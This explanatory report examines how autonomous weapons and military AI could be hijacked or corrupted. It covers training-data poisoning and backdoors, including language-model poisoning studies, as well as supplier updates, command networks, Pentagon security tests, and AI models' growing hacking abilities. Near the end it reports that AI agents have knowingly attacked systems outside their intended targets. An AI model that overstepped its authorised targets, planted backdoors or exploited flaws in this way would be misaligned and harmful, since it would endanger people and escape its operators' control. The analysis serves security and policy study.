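An attacker can also corrupt a recognition model before it is installed by poisoning its training data, which means adding false examples or changing the labels on genuine ones. Poisoning may make the model worse at everything, which the owner will probably notice, or it may create a backdoor that has no effect until a trigger appears. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a model that reads stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow square on them, in which case it reads them as speed limit signs. A weapon's model could similarly ignore any vehicle that carried a certain mark, and the weapon would still pass ordinary tests.

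An attacker may need only a small number of false examples. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which poisoned inputs, sometimes fewer than 50, caused a chosen error in a neural network without reducing its overall performance. Larger models may be no harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that almost the same number of poisoned documents worked on language models with 600 million and with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), even though the larger ones trained on 20 times more clean text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts that number at 250 documents, or 0.00016 percent of the largest training run, and adds that 100 were generally too few.

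The backdoor in that experiment only made the models produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that this does not prove 250 documents could install complicated behaviour in a much larger model. Language models also train on text from the open internet, where anyone can publish. An army that trains a recognition model on its own drone footage gives outsiders less opportunity to tamper with the training data, so the attacker's main problem is getting poisoned examples into it at all.

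There are several ways round that problem. Developers often start from a model trained by someone else, which may contain a backdoor. They also compress models to fit the small computers on drones, and Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression set off the hidden behaviour, so tests of only the full-size model would have missed it. A system that learns from what its drones encounter in the field, as Scaleout's can, might also learn from false examples supplied by the enemy. Troops who know that a drone is filming them could show it misleading scenes for weeks, although somebody would still have to label those scenes wrongly or let the software label them.

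### Suppliers, updates and the command network

Ordinary computer intrusion may be a better way to attack an AI system than any of these specialised methods. Smith and Ingram consider it often more practical than crafted inputs, though they assume the attacker already has access to the computers. An intruder who can change the model's files does not need to design a pattern that still works after printing, in bad weather and at a distance. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong computer security the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI components.

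An attacker may get in through a supplier. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, notes that armed forces get much of this technology from private companies and add military security afterwards. Any component they buy may contain an accidental flaw or a deliberate backdoor. AI model files are a particular risk because some formats can run a program when opened. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site.

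An attacker who gets into a supplier's computers can send a harmful update to an entire fleet. Even if the weapons check that updates come from the supplier, this one would pass because it does. The attacker can use it to corrupt the weapons, or to plant a hidden way in and commandeer them later. The attacker may have to wait months for the supplier to release an update, and longer if the owner tests it first.

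The command network offers the most direct way to commandeer many weapons at once. An intruder there can send genuine orders through the network instead of forging them, but has to get past military network protections, understand how the staff plan missions, and avoid their notice. The intruder can act at any moment if a weapon takes orders during flight, but has to change the mission before launch if the weapon receives all its orders beforehand.

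An intruder can use a decision-support system to act through the owner's staff. Someone who alters the data or the model behind a list of recommended targets could lead an officer to approve a strike the enemy had chosen. The weapon, its crew and its data link would work normally. Asking the software to explain its recommendation might not reveal the tampering. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a truck so that the model still labelled it correctly but attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky behind it.

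### Insiders and captured weapons

Insiders can use any of these routes without breaking in. A technician can load a false update, a data labeller can mislabel images, and an operator can misuse a genuine login. Security measures that keep out strangers do little against people who need access to do their jobs. But insiders run a high personal risk, and most can access only one part of the system.

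An enemy who captures a weapon mainly gains knowledge to use against the rest of the fleet, such as details of the weapon's recognition model, its message formats and perhaps its secret keys. Xie and colleagues list reverse engineering among the reasons for capturing a drone. Expendable drones fly over enemy territory in large numbers and some fail to explode, so an army cannot expect to keep every copy out of enemy hands.

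How much an attacker gains from knowing the model depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simple image-recognition model that was right 73 percent of the time. Digital attacks cut its accuracy to 8 percent when the attackers knew everything about the model, and to 18 percent when they knew neither its design nor its training data, so a captured copy would have helped only modestly. A copy would have been nearly essential in the umbrella experiments, where the patterns that worked best at close range scored 53.6 percent on a digital measure of success against the models the researchers had designed them for, but 4 percent against other models.

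### Klincewicz's argument against deployment

Klincewicz, the philosopher who argued in 2018 that any machine good enough to replace soldiers will be hackable, had set out the case step by step three years earlier. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, was answering the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had proposed giving weapons an "ethical governor", software that would permit an attack only if it complied with the laws of war and the rules of the mission. Machines do not panic, tire or seek revenge, so Arkin expected them to commit fewer war crimes than soldiers. If so, using them could be morally permissible and perhaps even a duty. Klincewicz grants that engineers will overcome the technical obstacles, and argues that the moral case fails anyway:

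1. To act lawfully, a weapon must work out which facts matter. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Klincewicz illustrates it with a story by Daniel Dennett about robots sent to fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it. One robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery without considering that the bomb is on it too. Its successor tries to deduce every consequence of moving the wagon, including that the walls will stay the same colour, and is still deducing when the bomb explodes. A weapon would also have to connect its internal symbols to the right things in the world, for example by telling a civilian from a fighter in civilian clothes.
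2. Software that can do this will be enormously complex. Klincewicz thinks no simple formula for intelligence exists, and expects a large collection of search programs for different situations.
3. Complex software contains more bugs than simple software, and testing will not find them all.
4. Hackers can exploit bugs to change what a program does. A criminal or terrorist group could therefore hijack the weapons.
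5. The harm from hijacked weapons would far outweigh the benefit of weapons that never panic or disobey. The moral case for deployment therefore fails, and the only way to keep the risk down is never to deploy such weapons.

Klincewicz finds the same conflict in the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons. The directive requires the weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures" that could lead to unintended attacks or to unauthorised people gaining control. It also requires safeties, protection against tampering and "information assurance". He argues that a weapon can meet the robustness requirement only with very complex software, which makes the protection requirement hard or impossible to meet.

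Klincewicz overstates a real trade-off. He takes the protection requirement to mean that weapons should be unhackable, but it only lists safeguards they must have. The robustness requirement itself covers loss of control to unauthorised people, so easily hijacked software would not meet it, however well it chose targets. The directive requires designers to keep both kinds of failure rare, which is difficult but not contradictory.

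### Testing the steps

Whether a weapon needs such sophisticated software to act lawfully depends on where it operates. A loitering munition that attacks radar transmitters, or an interceptor that attacks drones, does not have to judge whether a man in a doorway is a fighter. People make many of the legal judgments beforehand, when they choose the area, time and type of target. Klincewicz's first step is much more convincing for a machine meant to replace infantry in a city, the kind of weapon Arkin's moral case was about.

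The link between complexity and bugs does not apply directly to learned models. A bug is usually an error that a programmer made and can correct. A learned model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and the program that runs it may be fairly short. Making the model ten times larger does not add ten times as many programming errors. Klincewicz says in a note that he does not explicitly consider solutions based on machine learning, which has since become the usual way to build recognition software.

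Learned models have weaknesses of their own, however. Amoroso and colleagues argue that no software patch can prevent misleading inputs or poisoning, because both exploit the way deep learning works. Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic, and say that once the owner has detected an attack, updating the model against that particular example is often trivial. In their test on radar images, simulated metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a model's accuracy score from 57 to 32 percent, and retraining brought it back to 56. The two views are compatible, because an owner can train a model to resist a known trick but has no general fix for new ones. A learned model also needs conventional software to load, compress and run it, and that software has the usual bugs.

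So complexity probably brings exploitable weaknesses, though "bugs" is often the wrong word for them. Those weaknesses may not allow hijacking, because an attacker still needs a complete path from access to control. Klincewicz's main example is the buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has set aside memory for, and commands hidden in the excess may then run. The weaknesses of learned models usually let an attacker cause a wrong label, which is far less than commanding the weapon.

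Klincewicz also relies on past intrusions, including one in which militants in Iraq recorded video from American Predator drones but did not control them. The example is a fair warning about military security, but it does not support the prediction that autonomous weapons, if deployed, will certainly be "hacked and hijacked".

The last step is a comparison of harms that Klincewicz does not carry out. He takes it for granted that hijacked weapons would do much more harm than soldiers who break the laws of war, and admits that this needs a more rigorous defence. Deployment would reduce harm overall if

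harm avoided by replacing soldiers > chance of a hijacking × harm from a hijacking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weapons would prevent 100 unlawful deaths a year and that one hijacking would cause 2,000. Deployment would then save lives if the chance of a hijacking was below 5 percent a year. Rejecting deployment on these grounds requires evidence that the chance is higher, and the existence of bugs is not enough to establish that. The comparison also depends on what the weapons replace. If they replace remotely piloted drones, which an enemy can also hijack, only the additional risk counts against them.

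### A weapon with no link

The main reply to Klincewicz is that a remote attacker cannot exploit bugs in a weapon designed to receive nothing from outside after launch. Klincewicz accepts that closing the "communication gateway" would make a weapon difficult or impossible to hijack, even if its software was full of bugs. Autonomy makes this possible, since a remotely piloted drone is useless without its link. On this view, greater autonomy gives an enemy less opportunity to take over a weapon.

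Klincewicz objects that sealing a weapon has too many drawbacks. A sealed weapon would be like an artillery shell that picks its own target, and it would suit only stable, predictable places such as open desert or water. If it killed innocent people although everyone had acted in good faith, it would be hard to say who was responsible. He adds that the weapon might still need satellite navigation, and that without it the software would have to work out its position from its surroundings, which is another complex problem. The objection about usefulness is now somewhat weaker, because jamming in Ukraine has made links so unreliable that a weapon able to finish its attack without one is valuable even in unpredictable places.

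Recall is a more serious problem. Vignard asks how operators would know that a weapon without communications was working correctly and had not been compromised. If they discovered a flaw during deployment, they might be unable to repair the weapon, recall it or shut it down. An enemy would also have more time to find and exploit a weakness unnoticed. These concerns grow with the length of the mission. An owner is less likely to want to recall a drone that attacks within ten minutes of launch than a weapon that waits for days, which may still be active after a ceasefire or after refugees have moved into the area.

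Any means the owner has of stopping a weapon is also a target for the enemy. Danks warns in the Increment interview that an adversary will try very hard to press any off button. He would have a person decide before the mission whether to send the weapon at all, knowing that recall may be impossible. The Danish drone that destroys itself after losing its link for a long time has a similar weakness. Self-destruction keeps a stray drone from attacking, but it also lets an enemy with a good jammer destroy the drone by blocking its link.

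Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owner needs to call off one mission in 100, the order gets through eight times out of ten, and each success saves five lives. The link then saves an average of 0.04 lives per mission. If an enemy who took over the weapon through the link would kill 50 people, the link would lead to more deaths than it prevented once takeovers succeeded in more than one mission in 1,250. Jamming makes the link less valuable because fewer orders to stop get through. Longer missions make it more valuable because there is more time for something to go wrong, but they also give the attacker more time.

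Which orders a link can carry matters as much as whether the weapon has a link at all. If the weapon accepts new targets by radio, an intruder may be able to choose them. If it accepts only an order to abort, and the rest of its software is well separated from the receiver, an intruder can do little more than stop it. The owner would lose some missions to false abort orders but could still call off an attack.

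Any weapon that uses a camera takes in outside information, even if its maker has removed the radio, and an enemy may control what is in view. The enemy could use this to deceive a simple recognition model. A vision-language model that followed instructions on signs would be a greater risk, because the enemy could also give it orders.

### Three degrees of control compared

The table compares a remotely piloted drone, a supervised weapon that attacks by itself but that a person can stop or redirect by radio, and a sealed weapon that receives no orders after launch.

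| Route | Remotely piloted | Supervised | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data link | Jamming stops it; forged orders can give full control | Jamming removes the supervisor; forged orders can redirect it | No orders to jam or forge |
| Navigation signals | Pilot may notice and steer by video | Supervisor may notice and stop it | Only onboard checks can reveal the error |
| Misleading inputs | Enemy must also mislead the pilot | Supervisor may notice in time | Enemy need only mislead the model |
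| Poisoned data and backdoors | Little effect while the pilot picks targets | Can change the choice of target; supervisor may stop it | Can change the choice of target; nobody can stop it |
| Suppliers and updates | Can affect flight and communication | Can also affect the choice of target | Same, with no repair after launch |
| Command network | Intruder can give orders at any time | Intruder can give orders at any time | Intruder must act before launch |
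| Insiders | Can misuse the controls in flight | Can misuse the controls or alter the model | Must act before launch |
| Captured copy | Reveals the link | Reveals the link and the model | Reveals the model |

Autonomy removes the risks of relying on communication. If a weapon is sealed, meaning it has no communication link during its mission, an enemy cannot cut it off from a pilot, forge orders to it, or seize control of it through the ground station. An attacker who has only a transmitter will therefore find it harder to commandeer than a remotely piloted weapon.

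But autonomy also makes the recognition model more important and removes the person who might notice that it was wrong. Amoroso and colleagues observe that a human operator would never mistake a slightly altered picture of a bus for an ostrich, so they treat human control as a fail-safe. Adewumi and colleagues also argue that poisoning and backdoors make human oversight essential. A pilot who picks the target provides that check on every attack, but a supervisor provides it only if the weapon acts slowly enough and the link is working. Vignard adds that learned systems sometimes do surprising things that turn out well, so a supervisor who is used to surprises may not recognise a compromised weapon.

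An enemy can attack a supervised weapon through both its link and its model, which gives it more openings than either of the other two types. But a supervised weapon is also the only type that can attack when the link fails and lets the owner intervene when the link works. The owner has reason to do without the link if the enemy is good at jamming and forging signals, and reason to keep it if the enemy has got into a supplier's computers.

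Sealing a weapon also means an attacker has to act before launch. An intruder who alters the list of permitted targets by then has commandeered the weapon and needs no radio contact with it afterwards. The owner may find out while the weapon is still in the air, but has no way to stop it.

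## What do past attacks and security tests show?

The best-known attacks on military drones involved remotely piloted aircraft, and in the clearest case the attackers only watched the drones' video. Testers working for the US military have done much more, sometimes taking full control of a weapon's computers, but they had permission from the weapon's owner and often help as well.

### Drone video in Iraq and Afghanistan

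In December 2008 American forces captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from American drones. Militants had picked up the transmissions with commercial software that cost as little as $25.95, according to *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, IEEE Spectrum's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The software worked because some of the aircraft, including Predators, sent their video over an unprotected link. Senior military officials had reportedly dismissed this risk in 2004 (De Luce, 2009, *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*).

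A senior defence official said there was no evidence that the militants had jammed or taken control of the aircraft, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*. The official spoke anonymously and had an interest in playing down the incident, but the files on the laptop were only recordings.

The militants aimed to spy, which does not by itself compromise a drone, so the case is better evidence about how owners handle weaknesses than about hijacking. If the story about 2004 is right, the military left a known weakness open for about four years because its leaders underestimated an enemy with cheap software.

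### The stealth drone in Iran

In December 2011 Iran obtained an apparently undamaged American RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone. Both governments agree that Iran obtained the aircraft but disagree about how.

The hijacking claim comes from an Iranian engineer quoted anonymously in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. By this account, Iranian specialists used their own signal to overwhelm the satellite signal guiding the aircraft, and the false positions led it to land in Iran as if it had reached its home base. The engineer said they had learned the method from drones Iran had captured earlier, according to Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack*.

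A senior American official told Fox News that the claim that Iran had hijacked the aircraft was "ludicrous", and other officials blamed a malfunction. Several American specialists also doubted the claim, saying in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* that Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical obstacles, and probably many more. But the officials who blamed a malfunction could not explain how Iran had ended up with an intact aircraft.

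The security expert Bruce Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, also found the malfunction story unconvincing, because photographs suggested that the drone had neither crashed nor been shot down, and its fail-safes should have brought it home. He thought that taking control of it in the air would have required a serious security failure, since he assumed that strong encryption protected the command link.

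The spoofing the engineer described would not require breaking that encryption, because it attacks the navigation signal. If the engineer's story is true, Iran commandeered the drone crudely, by choosing where it landed. Iranian lawmakers said afterwards that they were "in the final steps" of breaking the aircraft's secret code, so even by their account Iran could not yet use its software. If the Americans are right, the loss was an accident. Either way, Iran gained an advanced aircraft to study, which is a form of proliferation.

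### Demonstrations on civilian machines

Researchers have shown that parts of the Iranian story are possible, at least with civilian equipment. In June 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys sent false satellite signals to deceive a small helicopter drone hovering over White Sands, New Mexico. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so it dropped towards the ground, and a safety pilot had to take over. The drone relied on the open civilian signal, which carries no proof of who sent it, but military receivers can use an encrypted signal that is much harder to forge. The consumer drones in the umbrella experiments were also not built to withstand an enemy.

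A car is a better example of the complete path from access to control. In 2015 researchers broke into an internet-connected component of a Jeep Cherokee and moved from there to the internal network that links the car's main functions. They could then shut off the engine and control the brakes from a distance, according to GAO's 2018 report on weapon security. The car's maker never meant anyone to drive it remotely. But the researchers had first studied the car's software in detail, which is easy with a car that anyone can buy. To study a weapon as closely, an army would need a captured one or a source inside the manufacturer.

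### The war in Ukraine

Interference with drones is routine in Ukraine, usually through jamming to disable them. Spoofing, which aims to deceive drones, is also common. In late 2024 Ukrainian officials said that false satellite signals had sent some Russian Shahed attack drones off course, into Belarus or back towards Russia. A basic Shahed is not an autonomous weapon, because it flies to coordinates that its crew sets before launch. The Zaporizhzhia drone, with its readable recognition software, is a case of proliferation rather than interference.

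None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an autonomous weapon being turned against its owner. Such a case might be hard to recognise. Troops hit by their own drone could reasonably blame its recognition model, and a government that suspected a hijacking could call it a malfunction to avoid admitting a weakness that other enemies might look for.

### Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017

Official tests are better evidence of how weak the defences can be, because the testers recorded what they did. In its 2018 report, GAO found that nearly all the major American weapon programmes that had operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had flaws serious enough to threaten the weapon's mission. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapon systems used commercial or open-source software with unchanged default passwords, which the testers looked up online. Another team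 took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens and manipulate the system, and one team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

The nine seconds matter less than they seem to. A Pentagon test official told GAO that an enemy could spend months or years breaking in, so it makes little difference whether cracking a password takes a few hours or a few days.

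Owners were slow to fix flaws that testers had already found. In one case they had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Programme officials said they had a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on an error by the contractor. This is only one programme, but it suggests that a flaw found during development may still be there when the weapon enters service.

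The defenders often failed to react. One system had an intrusion alarm that detected the testers, but the alarm was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In another test, the operators noticed the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. A third group of operators needed outside help to restore their system.

Weapons were vulnerable partly because the military was late to address cybersecurity. Until about 2014, many officials did not think it applied to weapons, and Joint Staff officials told GAO that development of many current weapons had begun without any high-level security requirements. Cristina Chaplain, a GAO director, said in The Intercept's *"An Entire Generation" of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* that the military had relied on "security by obscurity", the belief that being secret and self-contained was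 enough to make a weapon almost safe.

Some programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. The testers and National Security Agency officials replied that this help makes up for limits that enemies do not face. One team had only 41 hours with a system. Another could not attack a contractor's company network, although the weapon depended on it. Most teams imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and generally did not test specialised parts such as industrial controls.

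Both sides have a point because attackers differ. A small armed group with no inside source would probably do worse than the testers, while a state that could spend two years on one weapon would probably do better.

### The test office's latest results

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported more mixed results in March 2026. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated 12 systems for survivability, which roughly means whether a system can keep doing its essential work under the attacks it is likely to face. Six were survivable, four were not and two were partly survivable. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the poor ratings. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30 percent, had been survivable.

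A rise from 30 to 50 percent is weak evidence of progress when there are only 12 systems. If the true rate were still 30 percent, chance alone would produce six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. The mix of systems also changes from year to year, and the rating covers physical attack and jamming as well as hacking.

DOT&E also observed that the military's own teams of attackers, called red teams, were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, but DOT&E added that the red teams needed more resources, which may explain part of the difficulty.

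DOT&E also reported that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to security testers. In ten of its 28 published evaluations, it lacked the data to fully judge how well the system worked, how usable it was or whether it would survive. Commanders allowed controlled, low-impact attacks during exercises but remained wary of anything that might disrupt training. DOT&E ran nine missions to test the physical security of military sites, and at several sites the teams found weaknesses that gave access to computers.

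Weapons increasingly depend on shared networks and cloud services, and DOT&E warned that this dependence concentrates the risks to several missions in one place. A weapon can pass its own test and still be exposed through a weaker system that sends it orders or data.

The office was still working out how to test AI. During fiscal 2025 it held three working groups on methods and tools for assessing military AI, including those red teams would use to attack it. The survivability ratings therefore provide little evidence about whether an enemy could mislead or poison a recognition model.

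### The Army's command network

A command network's security may matter more than any single drone's, because an intruder in the network can reach many weapons at once. The US Army's new network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The arms maker Anduril won a $100 million contract for a prototype, with partners including Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir.

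On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, signed an internal memo telling the Army to treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no record of what they did. The prototype also ran applications from other companies that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

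These weaknesses would have been especially useful to an insider, since a soldier with an ordinary login could have misused secret data without leaving a trace. Chiulli thought an outside enemy might also gain lasting, undetectable access. The published passages of the memo describe no actual intrusion, though, and a flaw in an application would not necessarily let anyone command a weapon.

Anduril said that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, but this did not address the memo's complaints about the rest of the network and the outside applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of the normal process of sorting flaws and reducing their risk. According to Collins (2025), the Army had resolved the risks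 it identified in the early version. All three replies came from organisations with a stake in the project, but a working security process should also produce harsh internal reviews of prototypes.

By the end of the same month, Anduril was advertising that soldiers had used the prototype to fire 26 live howitzer missions in an exercise. The Army then expanded it through a series of exercises with two infantry divisions, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the layer of software that carries data, applications and AI models across the network, as DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reported. Much of the force would then use one company's software, so a flaw in it could be shared on a very large scale.

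By August 2026 the Army's network combined more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Officials told reporters that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that scanning continues afterwards. During a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

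If the officials' description is accurate, the Army has addressed two of the memo's main complaints, about unchecked applications and the inability to see what was happening inside the system. Axios does not report what investigators found when they examined the isolated application, so it could have been a real attack caught in time or a false alarm. In battle, a false alarm can take a healthy application away from the soldiers who depend on it. Some soldiers at the exercise lost access to parts of the network because of connection problems, and others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup.

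### Cuts to the testers

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, which he expected to save $300 million a year. The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 authorised posts had risen to 45, according to the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The programme that runs the cyber assessments fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine. If those posts are filled, it has lost much less than the rest of the office.

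The number of weapon programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them. But the staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight.

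Weapons the Pentagon buys through a fast-track route get even less attention. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid some tests. Autonomous drones are likely to be bought this way because their software becomes outdated quickly.

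The cuts also make it harder to tell whether a drop in the number of flaws DOT&E reports over the next few years means that weapons have become safer or that fewer people are looking for flaws.

### From a flaw to control of a weapon

Security flaws are common in American weapons, but the tests leave out most of the steps a hijacker would have to take. The examples GAO published in 2018 end with testers watching screens, changing data or shutting down parts of a system. GAO left out details that would identify the weapons, so readers cannot tell whether "full control" of a system ever included the ability to choose a target and fire at it.

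Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers can take over the computers in 90 percent of weapons under development. An enemy can hijack the finished weapon only if the flaw survives into service, the enemy can reach the weapon, and controlling its computers lets the enemy choose its targets. If the chances of those three things are 50, 20 and 30 percent, the enemy succeeds in about 3 percent of attempts. If they are 90, 80 and 80 percent, the enemy succeeds in about 52 percent. In the earlier cost example, taking over the advanced weapon was cheaper than building it only if the chance of success was above 24 percent. Takeover would therefore be cheaper in the second case but not in the first, even though the test result is the same in both.

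There is more public evidence about some of these three chances than others. The programme that fixed one flaw in 20 suggests that flaws can easily survive into service. The break-ins at military sites suggest that an enemy who can get people close enough has some chance of reaching the computers. There is very little public evidence, for any autonomous weapon, about the third chance, which matters most for turning a weapon on its owner.

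Undisclosed evidence could point either way. DOT&E classifies many of its detailed results, which may include complete takeovers as well as failed attacks. Attackers also have reason to keep quiet, because an owner who learns of a flaw can repair it. GAO did report in 1996 that intruders had seized control of entire defence computer systems, many of which supported critical functions such as weapons. Those were real losses of control, but they involved supporting computers and happened long before armed drones were common.

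Nearly all of this evidence is American because the United States publishes audits of its own weapons, so it does not show that American weapons are easier to hijack than Russian or Chinese ones. The evidence is also a poor guide to the cheap drones used in large numbers at the front in Ukraine. Their makers have much less time to test them, and the enemy can recover downed ones every day.

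## How is AI changing the cost of building and of taking over such weapons?

AI models can now do much of the software work that builders and hijackers of autonomous weapons would otherwise need experts to do. A builder can use a model to write guidance code, and a hijacker can use one to search a weapon's code for flaws. But nearly all published tests of AI hacking targeted ordinary computers rather than weapons.

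### Finding and exploiting flaws

The American company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but released it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave it exercises that involve breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

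Real attacks involve many steps across many machines, so AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second network, which included the kind of computers that run physical machinery.

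AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had captured the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured the company network in three of ten. The industrial result is more relevant to weapons. Slayton doubted that attacks on machinery are cheap, mainly because the attacker has to understand the machinery as well as the computers. But a simulated industrial network is still much easier to learn about than a drone whose design is secret.

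Both simulated networks were easy targets because AISI gave the models access at the start, nobody defended the networks, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Some weapons may also be poorly defended, since operators in the Pentagon tests that GAO reviewed often failed to notice or stop the intruders.

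AISI measures the length of a task by how long an expert would need, and tracks the length that models can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

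The clearest figures on cost come from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers of flaws that software makers had already repaired. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. This used to be slow work for specialists. In a 2020 analysis that the researchers cite, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

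The researchers gave several models 18 patches for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows. Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks on each program. The Windows attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and would have been ready before any device on a typical Microsoft update schedule received the patches. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, produced two attacks on Firefox and none on Windows.

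A hijacker would need more than this. The Windows attacks gave full control only to someone who could already run programs on the machine, and the Firefox attacks targeted one component outside the full browser. In the Windows test, as with a captured weapon, the models had to work without source code, the human-readable form in which programmers write software. But they could tell where to look from the repair, and they had technical information that Microsoft publishes and a weapon maker would not.

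A hijacker does not need access to Mythos, a restricted model, to get these abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was only modestly better.

### The exercise on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. An unnamed American official later told the Associated Press that, in the same testing, the model had identified certain flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified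 US Government Systems, Official Says*.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that the agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody claims an outsider compromised a real system. Warner described break-ins, the step that matters most to a hijacker, but the official confirmed only that the model had found weaknesses. Warner's account was second-hand, the official was anonymous, and the NSA declined to comment.

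Even the cautious account is worrying, because classified systems should be among a government's best protected. But neither account mentions weapons, and neither explains how serious the flaws were or how much access the model had at the start. A model that starts with a valid login or the source code has a much easier job than an enemy outside the network.

### Agents that attack networks

The US Army wants to use AI for attacks as well as tests. Its cyber command is developing a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, which uses AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published by The Intercept, cites a document for potential contractors that describes tools "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and to find and neutralise targets. Bot Mutiny's summary of that reporting,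 *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), adds that the programme is mainly for offensive missions and that neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily. The Army had picked a bid by 20 October, according to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A drone's ground station is also a computer system, so such an agent could in principle attack one. Agents might also speed up Cyber Command's operations, which often take weeks or months. But on Maschmeyer's theory, an attacker who gains speed tends to lose control over the target, and early experience with agents fits that pattern. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told The Intercept that AI systems had knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. An army needs much closer control to capture and use a drone fleet than to break it.

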